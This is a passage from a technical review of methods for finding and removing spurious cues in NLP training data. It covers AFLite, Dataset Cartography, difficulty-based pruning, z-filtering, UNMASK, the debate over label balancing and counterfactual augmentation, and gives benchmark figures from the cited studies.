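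AFLite deleted an SNLI pair whose premise describes a woman about to run on a treadmill and whose hypothesis says she is preparing to sleep on it, which fits the "sleeping means contradiction" artifact. It also deleted a pair in which a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." A model could label that pair correctly either from word overlap or by understanding the sentences. AFLite kept a pair whose premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and whose hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". That pair is labeled neutral, though many readers would probably choose entailment.

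WinoGrande raises the same doubt. AFLite deleted a question about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting. The model has to decide whether "them" refers to the balls or the blocks. Sakaguchi and colleagues think the question contains a shortcut, since a model can match "exciting" to "loved" because both words are positive. But it is also common sense that animals play with what excites them.

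In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) built a detector for wrong labels by reversing the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training questions and measuring how confident RoBERTa was in each label during training. The detector flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 pairs. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 4% of the others. If AFLite kept all 15,000 flagged pairs, they would make up about 16% of the 92,000-pair set, compared with 3% of the original. That could account for much of the fall in human accuracy.

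### Keeping the examples a model is unsure about

Swayamdipta and colleagues propose a rule meant to exclude both trivial and mislabelled examples. They train a model on the full dataset and, after each pass (epoch), record the probability *p* it gives to the correct label of each example. The average of *p* over the epochs is the model's confidence, and the standard deviation of *p* is its variability. If *p* is 0.9 after every epoch, the confidence is 0.9 and the variability is zero, so the example is easy to learn. If *p* stays at 0.1, the example is hard to learn. If *p* alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, the confidence is 0.5 and the variability is 0.3, and they call the example ambiguous. Their rule keeps the third of the data with the highest variability.

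"Dataset Cartography" compared its selection method with AFLite by training RoBERTa-large on 33% of WinoGrande's training questions and testing it on the 273 original Winograd problems. The model scored 87.6% with the most ambiguous questions, 87.2% with the hardest, 86.6% with AFLite's selection, 85.6% with a random third and 83.9% with the questions on which it was most confident. Training on the full set gave 86.0%. The one-point lead of the ambiguous questions over AFLite's selection is about three problems. On WinoGrande's own development questions, the lead was 1.9 points.

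Models trained on only the ambiguous examples also scored higher on an adversarial version of the SQuAD questions, in question-and-sentence form: 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for the full set and 78.3% for a random third. For SNLI, they scored 63.5% overall on the diagnostic questions, compared with 61.8% for the full set.

Small differences on those diagnostics deserve little weight, though. Le Bras and colleagues and Swayamdipta and colleagues both trained RoBERTa-large on a random third of SNLI and tested it on the world-knowledge questions. The first group got 56.4%, well above their full-set score, and the second got 50.7%, slightly below theirs. The first figure is an average of five runs and the second is the best of three, which should favor the second, so the difference in reporting is unlikely to explain the gap. A gain of two or three points on these questions could easily come from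 details of the training.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also found that a model needs some easy examples, which is one reason not to delete them all. When they trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous 17% or less of WinoGrande, it never beat chance, even after several restarts, although training on a random 17% worked. Training succeeded when they replaced a tenth of the ambiguous questions with easy ones. On WinoGrande's development questions, the resulting model beat one trained on a random 17%, but on the Winograd problems it at best matched it. There is also evidence that a model can learn something from biased examples if it is trained on them in the right way.

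### Deleting hard examples instead

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, recommend nearly the opposite of AFLite. They recommend deleting the few examples that have the cue and are also hard to solve without it, arguing that a network learns the shortcut mainly from these.

Most of their evidence comes from images, but they ran one experiment on text. They removed every MultiNLI pair with a negation word and ranked the rest by how badly BERT predicted them early in training. Then they added "never" to the end of either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest of the 57,498 contradictions and trained again. To test whether BERT had learned to associate "never" with contradiction, they added the word to neutral and entailed test pairs and recorded the accuracy on whichever label did worse. This accuracy was 67.4% with no "never" in training, 55.2% with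 it in the easiest contradictions, and 1.0% with it in the hardest.

The loss function may explain this. An example that a model already solves contributes almost no gradient, so an easy contradiction containing "never" does little to strengthen the model's reliance on that word. In corresponding experiments with images, networks picked up the cue from easy examples in the first few epochs and later abandoned it. When a contradiction is hard, using the cue may be the only quick way to lower the loss. The 100 hardest pairs probably include many wrong labels, which even a skilled model could not predict, so the effect may be smaller for correctly labeled hard pairs.

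In Mulchandani and Kim's main image experiment, a network classified photos of faces as male or female, and only the men in the training set wore glasses. Deleting the hardest 10% of the photos of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Deleting up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, did not help. AFLite would tend to delete those same easy photos. The training set contained no women with glasses, so glasses still indicated a man perfectly, however many of those photos were deleted. In SNLI, by contrast, deleting easy pairs leaves a larger share of pairs on which the shortcut fails. This difference doesn't fully explain why deleting the easy photos didn't help, because Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern with negation in MultiNLI, where a few neutral and entailed pairs do contain negation words.

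Their method also depends on how strong the cue is. When the cue is weak, the examples that have it are spread evenly from easy to hard, and one can delete the hardest examples in each class without knowing which have the cue. A strong cue makes the examples that have it look easy. In MultiNLI, the easiest quarter of the training set contains almost half of the examples with the cue, and the hardest quarter contains only 15% of them. Deleting the hardest examples would mainly remove those without the cue. For such data, Mulchandani and Kim need labels showing which examples have the cue, and they delete the hardest examples that have it.

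Deletion using these labels raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group when test pairs are grouped by label and by whether they contain the cue. An older method that uses the same labels to give more weight to groups with high loss did slightly better on both measures, with 77.7% worst-group accuracy and 81.4% average accuracy.

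### When the right choice depends on the class

In *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) tried deleting easy examples and hard ones, varying the choice separately for each class. Their training set had 1,269 sexist and 8,272 non-sexist messages. One of their difficulty scores, EL2N, is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct label early in training. Mulchandani and Kim use the same score.

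The table shows BERT's results after deleting 30% of each class according to EL2N. EXIST and EDOS are sexism datasets from other sources. The score is macro-F1, which gives the sexist and non-sexist classes equal weight.

| Deleted from the training set | EXIST | EDOS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5 | 53.4 |
| A random 30% of the whole set | 36.6 | 48.5 |
| Easy examples from both classes | 35.9 | 43.0 |
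| Hard sexist, easy non-sexist | 36.9 | 50.5 |
| Hard examples from both classes | 52.8 | 59.3 |
| Easy sexist, hard non-sexist | 58.2 | 61.4 |

A classifier that never labels anything sexist would score about 34 on EXIST and 43 on EDOS. The original model's EXIST score is not far above that, and deleting easy examples from both classes lowers BERT's score to almost exactly that level. Most of the improvement comes from deleting hard non-sexist messages, which makes BERT more likely to label a message sexist.

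Bandyopadhyay and colleagues looked for shortcuts with software that finds word patterns typical of one class, such as "women should" in sexist messages. These patterns were common in the easy sexist messages, but also in the hard non-sexist ones. Many of the hard non-sexist messages began as sexist messages that people had edited just enough to make them harmless. The edits kept the words about gender to stop models from relying on them.

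The shortcut of labelling messages that contain "women should" as sexist gives the wrong answer on these edited messages, so deleting them makes the shortcut more accurate in the training set. The better scores on EXIST and EDOS may therefore come partly from a shortcut that also works there. On HateCheck, a set of handcrafted examples for testing such detectors, the gains were not statistically significant. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this is because HateCheck is small and unusual, but one would also expect a shortcut to fail on its examples.

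### Why the rules disagree

An example can be hard because the cue points to the wrong label, because it requires a lot of skill, or because its label is wrong. A single difficulty score doesn't distinguish between these causes. AFLite keeps every hard example, including the mislabelled ones. Mulchandani and Kim delete examples that require a lot of skill, and if they lack labels for the cue, they may also delete the examples that would have taught the model not to rely on it.

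*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) analyses when the cue dominates the difficulty score. Suppose the cue agrees with the label in a fraction α of examples, and let βₛ and β꜀ be the strengths of the cue and of the feature the model should learn. For a simplified, very wide network, the paper proves that if βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀, there is an early period in training when every example where the cue is right has a lower expected loss than guessing would give, and every example where the cue is wrong has a higher one. A difficulty score from that period therefore mostly shows whether the cue is right. When α is 0.95, the cue needs to be only about 11% stronger than the intended feature for this to happen.

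They experimented only on images. They kept 10% of each of four datasets, selected by different rules, and measured worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Easiest" and "hardest" refer to EL2N scores.

| Examples kept | Birds on land or water | Coloured digits | MetaShift photos | Cars in city or country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
| Hardest | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
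| Random | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's choice | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

Keeping the hardest images was much better than choosing images at random on the first two datasets and much worse on the other two. A rule tested on only one dataset may therefore do harm on another.

Fazla and Hashemi select images by first training a model that concentrates on whatever it learns fastest, so that it picks up the cue. They then train a second model to add what the first is missing. Each image's average loss during training gives it a score for the cue from the first model and a score for the intended feature from the second. They first keep images on which the cue fails. If there is room for more, they add images on which it works, and when they are keeping a large share of the data, they choose the ones whose intended feature is easiest. This is consistent with Mulchandani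 and Kim's conclusion that the harmful images are those with a helpful cue and a difficult intended feature. Nobody has yet shown that the two scores separate the cue from the intended skill as cleanly on text, where both often involve the same words.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, combined five difficulty and similarity scores with five selection rules on ten image and text datasets. How much a model relied on the cue depended on the score, the rule and the amount of data kept. Shubham, Sastry and Ap (2026), in *An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution*, found that the cue can also distort scores that estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions. They use a written description of the bias to help decide what to delete, and a vision-language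 model can write the description if necessary.

A filter can avoid the problem by testing for one shortcut. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, Liao and Melero (2026) wanted to teach a translation model with 7 billion parameters to use the terms in a glossary. For example, Spanish-speaking developers say "pull request" in English, while a general translator may produce "solicitud de extracción". An earlier version of the model produced every required term without the glossary in nearly half of the training examples. A model can get those examples right while ignoring the glossary, so Liao and Melero deleted them. An example counts as hard here only if the model gets a required term wrong without the glossary, and all the examples had to pass the same quality checks.

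Liao and Melero trained models on 76,000 glossary examples each and tested them on translation from English into German, Spanish and Russian. The model trained only on easy examples used the required term 78.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the model trained only on hard examples and 88.5% for one trained on a random sample. Keeping only hard examples therefore gained 11.2 points over keeping only easy ones, but just 1.4 points over not filtering. The 1.4-point gain is uncertain, because the random sample was about 52% hard and a separate mixture with exactly 50% hard examples scored 2.2 points lower, at 86.3%. They also trained only one model per mixture, and their significance tests cover variation in the test sentences but not between training runs.

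## Deleting examples by word statistics, and the limits of balancing

A difficulty score can show that an example is easy for a model, but not which cue makes it easy. A more direct method is to count how often each word appears with each label, then delete examples until the word no longer predicts the label. This requires deciding which words should not predict a label. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, that no single word should.

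They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Their example is the word "amazing" in a film review. It usually signals praise, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader considers the whole sentence before judging. They accept that a system built only to sort reviews should use "amazing". Their condition applies to data meant to teach or test understanding of language, where the answer should depend on how words combine.

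### Why more data does not remove the bias

Gardner and colleagues model the writing of a dataset as biased sampling. Suppose "amazing" appears equally often with positive and negative labels in some source, and a person draws examples from it at random. Whenever "amazing" comes with a negative label, the person throws the example away with probability *r* and draws again. Every example the person keeps goes into the dataset.

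Of every 200 examples drawn that contain "amazing", 100 are positive and all of them stay. The other 100 are negative, and 100(1 − *r*) of them stay. The proportion of positive labels among examples with the word is therefore

*p*(positive | "amazing") = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

This is one half with no bias (*r* = 0), 0.56 when *r* is 0.2, 0.67 when *r* is 0.5, and 1 when *r* is 1. The outcome resembles what happens when writers associate a word with a label, although nobody writes a dataset this way.

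The formula does not include dataset size. Collecting more examples from the same source reduces random error, which brings the measured proportion closer to 1/(2 − *r*) rather than to one half.

Hiring more writers can help if their habits differ, because one person's bias may cancel another's. But it does not help with habits they share, such as those SNLI's workers may have picked up from the example in their instructions.

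### A test for biased words

To find biased words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the proportion of those occurrences that have a given label, and *p*₀ is the proportion expected without bias. For NLI, which has three labels, *p*₀ is 1/3. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation.

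Suppose 40% of a word's occurrences are in contradictions. If the word occurs 100 times, the standard error is 0.047 and *z* is about 1.4, which could easily be chance. If it occurs 1,600 times, the standard error is 0.012 and *z* is about 5.7.

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words. At a significance level of 1%, chance alone would flag around 280 of them for any one label. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by 28,000 (the Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold for *z* to about 5. The word with 40% contradictions crosses this threshold after roughly 1,230 occurrences.

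Earlier searches, including Gururangan and colleagues', ranked words by how strongly they predict a label and ignored words below an arbitrary frequency. This method finds "sleeping" and "nobody" but misses common words that appear only slightly more often with one label. The *z* test flagged far more words in SNLI. The two words with the strongest evidence for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and "there" had the strongest evidence for entailment.

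A high *z* means that a link between a word and a label is unlikely to be chance. It doesn't show that the link is strong, because *z* also grows with the number of occurrences, or that a model uses the word. To test whether models use such words, Gardner and colleagues took ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, trained on SNLI. For each label they chose the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model one word at a time, as either the premise or the hypothesis, and left the other sentence empty. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-*z* words than for the low-*z* words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, an entailment dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2.2 points.

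The models have clearly learned the word statistics, but the experiment is weaker evidence of how they judge full sentences. Gardner and colleagues warn that a word may have a different effect in context. A model given only one word also has little to base its prediction on except how often that word appeared with each label.

After balancing the labels, they also applied the test to the ambiguous SNLI examples that Swayamdipta and colleagues recommend keeping. Far fewer words crossed the threshold than in a random SNLI sample of the same size. The sizes had to match because deleting data at random also lowers *z*. So a filter can remove many word cues without counting words.

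### Filtering by the *z*-statistic

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, turn the test into a filter. They apply it to more than single words. Their features also include pairs of adjacent words, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, the share of its words that also appear in the premise, and the label that a BERT model predicts from the hypothesis alone. The method, *z*-filtering, builds a new dataset from a pool of candidates:

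1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. Take a batch of candidates. For each label, list the 20 features with the highest *z* in the dataset built so far.
3. Accept a candidate if it has none of the features listed for its own label, and reject it otherwise.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the pool is empty.

Suppose "sleeping" is on the list for contradiction. The filter rejects any new contradiction containing the word but can still accept neutral and entailed pairs that contain it. As those accumulate, the link between "sleeping" and contradiction weakens until the word drops off the list, and the filter can then accept contradictions with "sleeping" again. The filter therefore reduces the strongest cues to a common level but does not remove them entirely. In one dataset that Wu and colleagues built from SNLI, the highest *z* fell from over 400 to about 17, still well above the threshold of 5,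 and the leading features for each label all had nearly the same value. The drop does not come from having fewer examples, because this dataset is larger than SNLI.

The filter also kept only 127,000 of SNLI's 549,000 pairs. Much of this loss probably comes from making the prediction from the hypothesis alone uninformative. If that prediction is right for 70 of every 100 pairs, the filter has to delete correctly predicted pairs until they make up a third of what remains. It can then keep all 30 pairs where the prediction is wrong but only 15 where it is right, so it deletes 55 of the 100.

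To replace the lost data, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, to write new pairs in the style of SNLI. The filter rejected about 85% of these pairs. The researchers see this as confirmation that GPT-2 had learned and was reproducing SNLI's artifacts. That is probably right, but the filter also rejects 77% of SNLI itself, so most of the 85% reflects how strict the filter is.

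They then trained the generator further to raise the probability of SNLI pairs that pass the filter and lower that of the biased words in rejected pairs. They generated five million new pairs with it, discarded those whose labels had low probability under a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, and applied the *z*-filter to the rest.

The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy after training on different versions of the data. "Hard" test pairs are those that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. The HANS scores are for models trained on versions of MNLI and cover both halves of HANS.

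| Training data | SNLI | SNLI, hard | MNLI | MNLI, hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 |
| Filtered original | 84.9 | 80.5 | – | – | – |
| Original plus filtered new pairs | 90.7 | 81.8 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Filtered original plus filtered new pairs | 88.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 67.7 |

Deletion alone lowered the SNLI score by 5.5 points and raised the score on the hard pairs by only 0.2, well within the variation between runs. The gap between the two scores shrank from 10 points to 4, so the model depended less on the hypothesis alone, but it did not get better at the pairs where that cue fails. Wu and colleagues do not report a model trained on a random 127,000 pairs. Such a model might have done worse on the hard pairs, which would suggest that the filter's choice of examples helped.

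Adding new pairs worked much better. The combination with the best hard scores lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on SNLI and 0.7 on MNLI but raised it by 13.3 on HANS. Cutting its SNLI version to 549,000 pairs left the hard score at 82.4%, so most of the gain does not depend on having more data. Keeping the whole original dataset and adding filtered pairs gave smaller gains but did not lower in-distribution accuracy.

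The final filtering step contributed little to that second result. When Wu and colleagues added the same number of new SNLI pairs without *z*-filtering them, the hard score was 81.5%, compared with 81.8% with filtering. The new pairs were already less biased because the generator had been trained on which pairs the filter kept or rejected. With pairs from the original generator, the score was 80.9%.

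The gains were also smaller for stronger models. Averaged over five difficult test sets, training on the new data added 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base, 1.2 for RoBERTa-large and 1.1 for the largest ALBERT.

### Searching for cues automatically

Wu and colleagues had to choose the list of features themselves, but *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to do this. GPT-4o reads small batches of MNLI pairs without their labels and proposes cues, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for a pair. One cue, for example, is true if the shared words make up more than half of the shorter sentence. A second language model checks that the code matches its description. *UNMASK* then tests each cue for a statistical link with a label, first on one part of a 5,000-pair sample and again on the rest.

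GPT-4o made 625 proposals, and Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten with the best scores. Most were familiar, including three versions of word overlap, several cues involving negation, and a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.

The next step checks whether a trained model uses the cue. GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the code no longer returns true but the correct label stays the same. One contradiction pairs the premise that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form with the hypothesis that neither may, because no one knows the style. In the rewritten version, the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown", which preserves the contradiction but removes the listed negation words. If the model now gives contradiction a lower probability, it was relying on those words.

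By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation words lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8. These figures are upper limits, because a rewrite often removes several cues at once. A human reviewer also judged that 5 of 50 sampled NLI rewrites did not clearly keep their label.

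The test did not show that either model used the tenth cue, a word such as "always" in the premise combined with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. This cue had the strongest link with its label of all ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that models do not necessarily use a cue just because it is strongly linked to a label in the data. The conclusion is reasonable in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. The test had only 27 distinct pairs, and the average drop of 7.4 points was close to the drop for negation words. With more pairs, the test might well have detected use of the cue.

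They then used the confirmed cues to balance the training data, so that each cue appeared equally often with every label. Retraining BERT on the balanced examples raised its HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 56.8%. The best result, 65.0%, came from adding weights to product of experts, a change to the training loss. This method lowered MNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

Balancing worked better for toxicity in online comments, where the cues include mentions of demographic groups. UNMASK found cues that mention six of the eight groups, while a search for single words found only insults. Retraining only BERT's last layer on examples balanced with UNMASK's cues raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that relied on people to label the groups. The same retraining gave 68.2% with single words that passed the same statistical test as UNMASK's cues. With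 product of experts, however, accuracy was higher using single words (69.3%) than using UNMASK's cues (66.0%).

This method can find only cues that a line of code can check for, so it misses topic, style and other cues that depend on meaning.

### The case against full balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe filtering as one side of an arms race. Designers delete the examples that current models solve easily, larger models learn to solve the rest, and designers respond with a stricter filter. On HellaSwag, a filtered test of common sense, the first models scored 47% and later ones 93%. On WinoGrande, scores rose from 79% to 90%. They say such gains usually take a year or two, and they interpret them as a sign that larger models exploit increasingly subtle cues. The scores alone can't show this, because models that had learned more of the intended skill would also have improved.

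Their main argument is that balancing single words does too little, balancing every combination of words does too much, and even a perfect balance between the two would remove useful knowledge. This argument doesn't depend on the arms race.

They show why single words are not enough with a tiny sentiment dataset:

| Text | Label | Use |
|---|---|---|
| very good | positive | training |
| very bad | negative | training |
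| not good | negative | training |
| not bad | positive | training |
| not very good | negative | test |
| good | positive | test |

Each of the four words appears once with each label in training, so this is a competency problem as Gardner and colleagues define it. A model can still get every training example right by memorising the word pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive, because the text contains "very good", and it will have no basis for labelling "good".

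There is good evidence for this outside toy examples. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted training examples, which reduced thousands of links between features and labels. Models trained on the reweighted data were still biased, and their bias toward word pairs grew worse. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (2023) goes further and argues that subtle biases remain hidden in filtered training sets, where they are harder to track. It proposes training mostly on biased examples and testing on examples that contradict the bias, so that a model can't do well by relying on it.

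Wu and colleagues balanced word pairs as well. But 28,000 words can form 784 million ordered pairs, and most of these will occur too rarely for a statistical test to detect a bias. Longer phrases are rarer still. Gardner and colleagues admit that their choice to balance single words is somewhat arbitrary.

The argument that balancing can go too far uses the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

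| First input | Second input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose each example in a dataset has two inputs that together determine the label, though neither predicts it alone. Balancing the pairs would require adding each example again with the opposite label, and the inputs would then no longer predict the label. The same happens in any dataset if one balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, because each complete text must then appear equally often with every label.

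This is correct, but nobody would want to build such a dataset, since half the labels in the XOR example would be wrong. Balancing pairs destroys XOR because each pair is the whole input. In longer texts, a pair can appear with either label while every label stays correct. Suppose we add four examples to the sentiment dataset: "not very good" (negative), "not very bad" (positive), "good" (positive) and "bad" (negative). Each individual word is still balanced, and now "very good" and "very bad" are too. Only "not good" and "not bad" still predict a label.

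Schwartz and Stanovsky rule this out by assuming that balancing is the last step in making a dataset, so nobody can add longer examples afterward. That assumption fits filters such as AFLite, which only delete examples, but not methods that write new ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky also leave open whether there is a middle point where every spurious link is gone and enough signal remains. The dataset of Wu and colleagues had much weaker spurious links for words, word pairs and several other features, and BERT still reached 88.1% on SNLI after training on it, so substantial balancing can leave plenty to learn. But the dataset still contained detectable artifacts, so it is not an example of that middle point.

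Finally, Schwartz and Stanovsky think a model should learn what is usually true and use it when the context does not settle the matter. Writers leave most of what they mean unstated, and readers fill the gaps with such defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, although someone may get one they didn't want. If a designer balanced the data until gifts appeared equally often with happiness and unhappiness, a model could no longer learn this default.

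This knowledge is useful, but balancing a training set doesn't necessarily remove it. Schwartz and Stanovsky recognise that a dataset could balance out a general statement, such as who the US president is, while keeping a more specific one that includes the year. A pretrained model has also been trained on many mentions of gifts in ordinary text before the balanced data, and would probably keep at least some of that knowledge. Schwartz and Stanovsky do, however, want models to unlearn social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession.

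A default also does harm when a model applies it too confidently. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa sentiment model a sentence in which a film, "to my great surprise", turned out differently than expected. A reader can't tell from the sentence whether the surprise was pleasant. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for tracing its prediction all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model that declines to answer or asks for more context in such cases.

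They also propose adding more negation, sarcasm and metaphor to training data, and giving a pretrained model a handful of examples instead of a large training set. They acknowledge that a few examples can also contain cues, and that the model may have already learned others in pretraining.

They also concede that partial balancing removes some spurious links, improves generalisation and makes training more efficient, and they cite AFLite and "Dataset Cartography" as evidence. They object to the goal of removing every such link. A designer who wants to balance some features still has to decide which ones.

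### Choosing what to balance

*Informativeness and Invariance* distinguishes between words that Gardner and colleagues treat alike. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

The paper works out what it would take for no word to predict the label, using a toy grammar in which every sentence names a food, affirms or negates something about it, and ends with an adjective. Three conditions have to hold:

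- Reviewers like every food equally.
- Negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- Reviewers negate exactly half of their sentences.

A designer could reasonably aim for the first condition. The last would require people to write "wasn't amazing" as often as "was amazing", which they don't. A richer grammar would add more conditions of this kind.

The paper recommends focusing on words like "pizza", which predict the label even though replacing them would not change it. This mostly addresses the concern about losing useful knowledge, but someone who understands the task has to pick the words.

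UNMASK's results show that its automatic check can detect when a model depends heavily on a word, but a person still has to judge whether it should. On two sets of film reviews, the cues it found were nearly all opinion words such as "superb" and "awful". Rewriting reviews without these words, while keeping the opinion the same, changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average, so no cue passed the check. Ravuru and Srivastava call this the expected result, because such words express what the task measures. But in the toxic comments, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" passed with the largest effect of any cue. Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 66 points. Yet insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "awful" is part of what makes a review negative.

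The cue may also be a concept that many words can express. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) considers reviews in which any mention of food might be correlated with a particular rating. Balancing a concept by deletion means discarding examples with the majority label. In a heavily biased dataset, this removes a large share of the examples and lowers accuracy, so the paper also generates new examples for the rarer labels.

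Balancing has a more basic limit for features that a model needs. Joshi and colleagues compared two features of MNLI. One was an irrelevant "!!" that they added to the end of some hypotheses. The other was word overlap, which matters because changing the shared words often changes the label. For each feature, they made two training sets, such as one with high overlap and one with low overlap, with the labels equally common within each. They trained RoBERTa-large on one set and tested it on both kinds of pair.

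The model did about equally well on both kinds with "!!", but not with overlap. After training on high-overlap pairs, it did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially those where the right answer was entailment, although overlap had never predicted the label in its training data. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. A model needs to know a synonym to see that "cold for the whole week" entails "cold for the entire week", but it needs to know geography to see that someone who lives in northern Canada lives somewhere cold.

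Training on only one kind of pair is a severe test, since a normal balanced dataset would include both. Still, the result shows that breaking the link between overlap and the label does not teach a model the skills that overlap had replaced. Deletion cannot add examples of the rare kinds, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that learning those skills requires either more such examples or a larger model that can learn from the few available.

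## Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

Editing can create some of the kinds of example that a dataset lacks, which filtering cannot do. In counterfactual augmentation, an editor makes the smallest edit that changes an example's correct label, and the model trains on both the original and the edited version.

Suppose a reviewer complains of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gives the film 3 stars out of 10. An editor makes the review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The editor left "sports" unchanged, so the word now appears once with each label, and the pair gives a model no reason to treat it as a sign of a bad review. But the editor changed the rating along with the label, so a model can still learn that "8 stars" means positive without using the rest of the review.

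### Film reviews and SNLI

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers 65 cents per edit. The workers reversed the sentiment of 2,440 IMDb film reviews, 1,707 of them for training. For natural language inference (NLI), they started from about 1,670 SNLI training pairs. They rewrote the premise to fit each of the two other labels, then did the same with the hypothesis, so each original pair gained four edited versions.

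A linear classifier trained on the original reviews scored 80.0% on other original reviews and 51.0% on edited ones, which is about chance. It associated "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. After training on both versions, it scored 83.7% on original reviews and 87.3% on edited ones, and those two words no longer predicted the label.

The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent. Both columns use the same number of training examples, 3,400 for reviews and 8,300 for NLI.

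| Test | Unedited data only | Originals plus edits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| IMDb, edited reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |
| SNLI, original pairs | 77.8 | 73.5 |
| SNLI, edited premises | 44.6 | 64.6 |
| SNLI, edited hypotheses | 66.1 | 69.6 |

The edits improved sentiment accuracy on three kinds of unedited text. For NLI, accuracy rose only on pairs that the same workers had edited in the same way, and it fell on the only unedited test. The edits still weakened the hypothesis-only cue. A small network given only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on unedited pairs and 44.0% after training on the augmented set.

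Huang, Liu and Bowman ran the missing out-of-distribution test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020). They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 augmented pairs, random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the original 1,700 pairs, then tested each model on MNLI. Training on the augmented pairs gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. It gave worse results than both when the test hypotheses had the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" added.

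One likely reason is that an edited pair mostly repeats its original. The augmented set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. If editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, as Huang and colleagues assume, the money would be better spent on new examples.

### Edits teach only what they change

Joshi and He (2021) give a fuller explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their example, the premise describes a lady standing beside "her two children who are eating a pizza", which entails the hypothesis that the two children near the lady are eating something. If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, it becomes a contradiction. Changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction, but because the editor left "two"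 unchanged, it appears with both labels, as an irrelevant word would. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to check verbs and ignore numbers.

To test this, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. But it did worse than that model on two other types of edit, scoring 67.8% versus 75.2% on edits that replaced a word and 55.0% versus 69.3% on edits involving negation.

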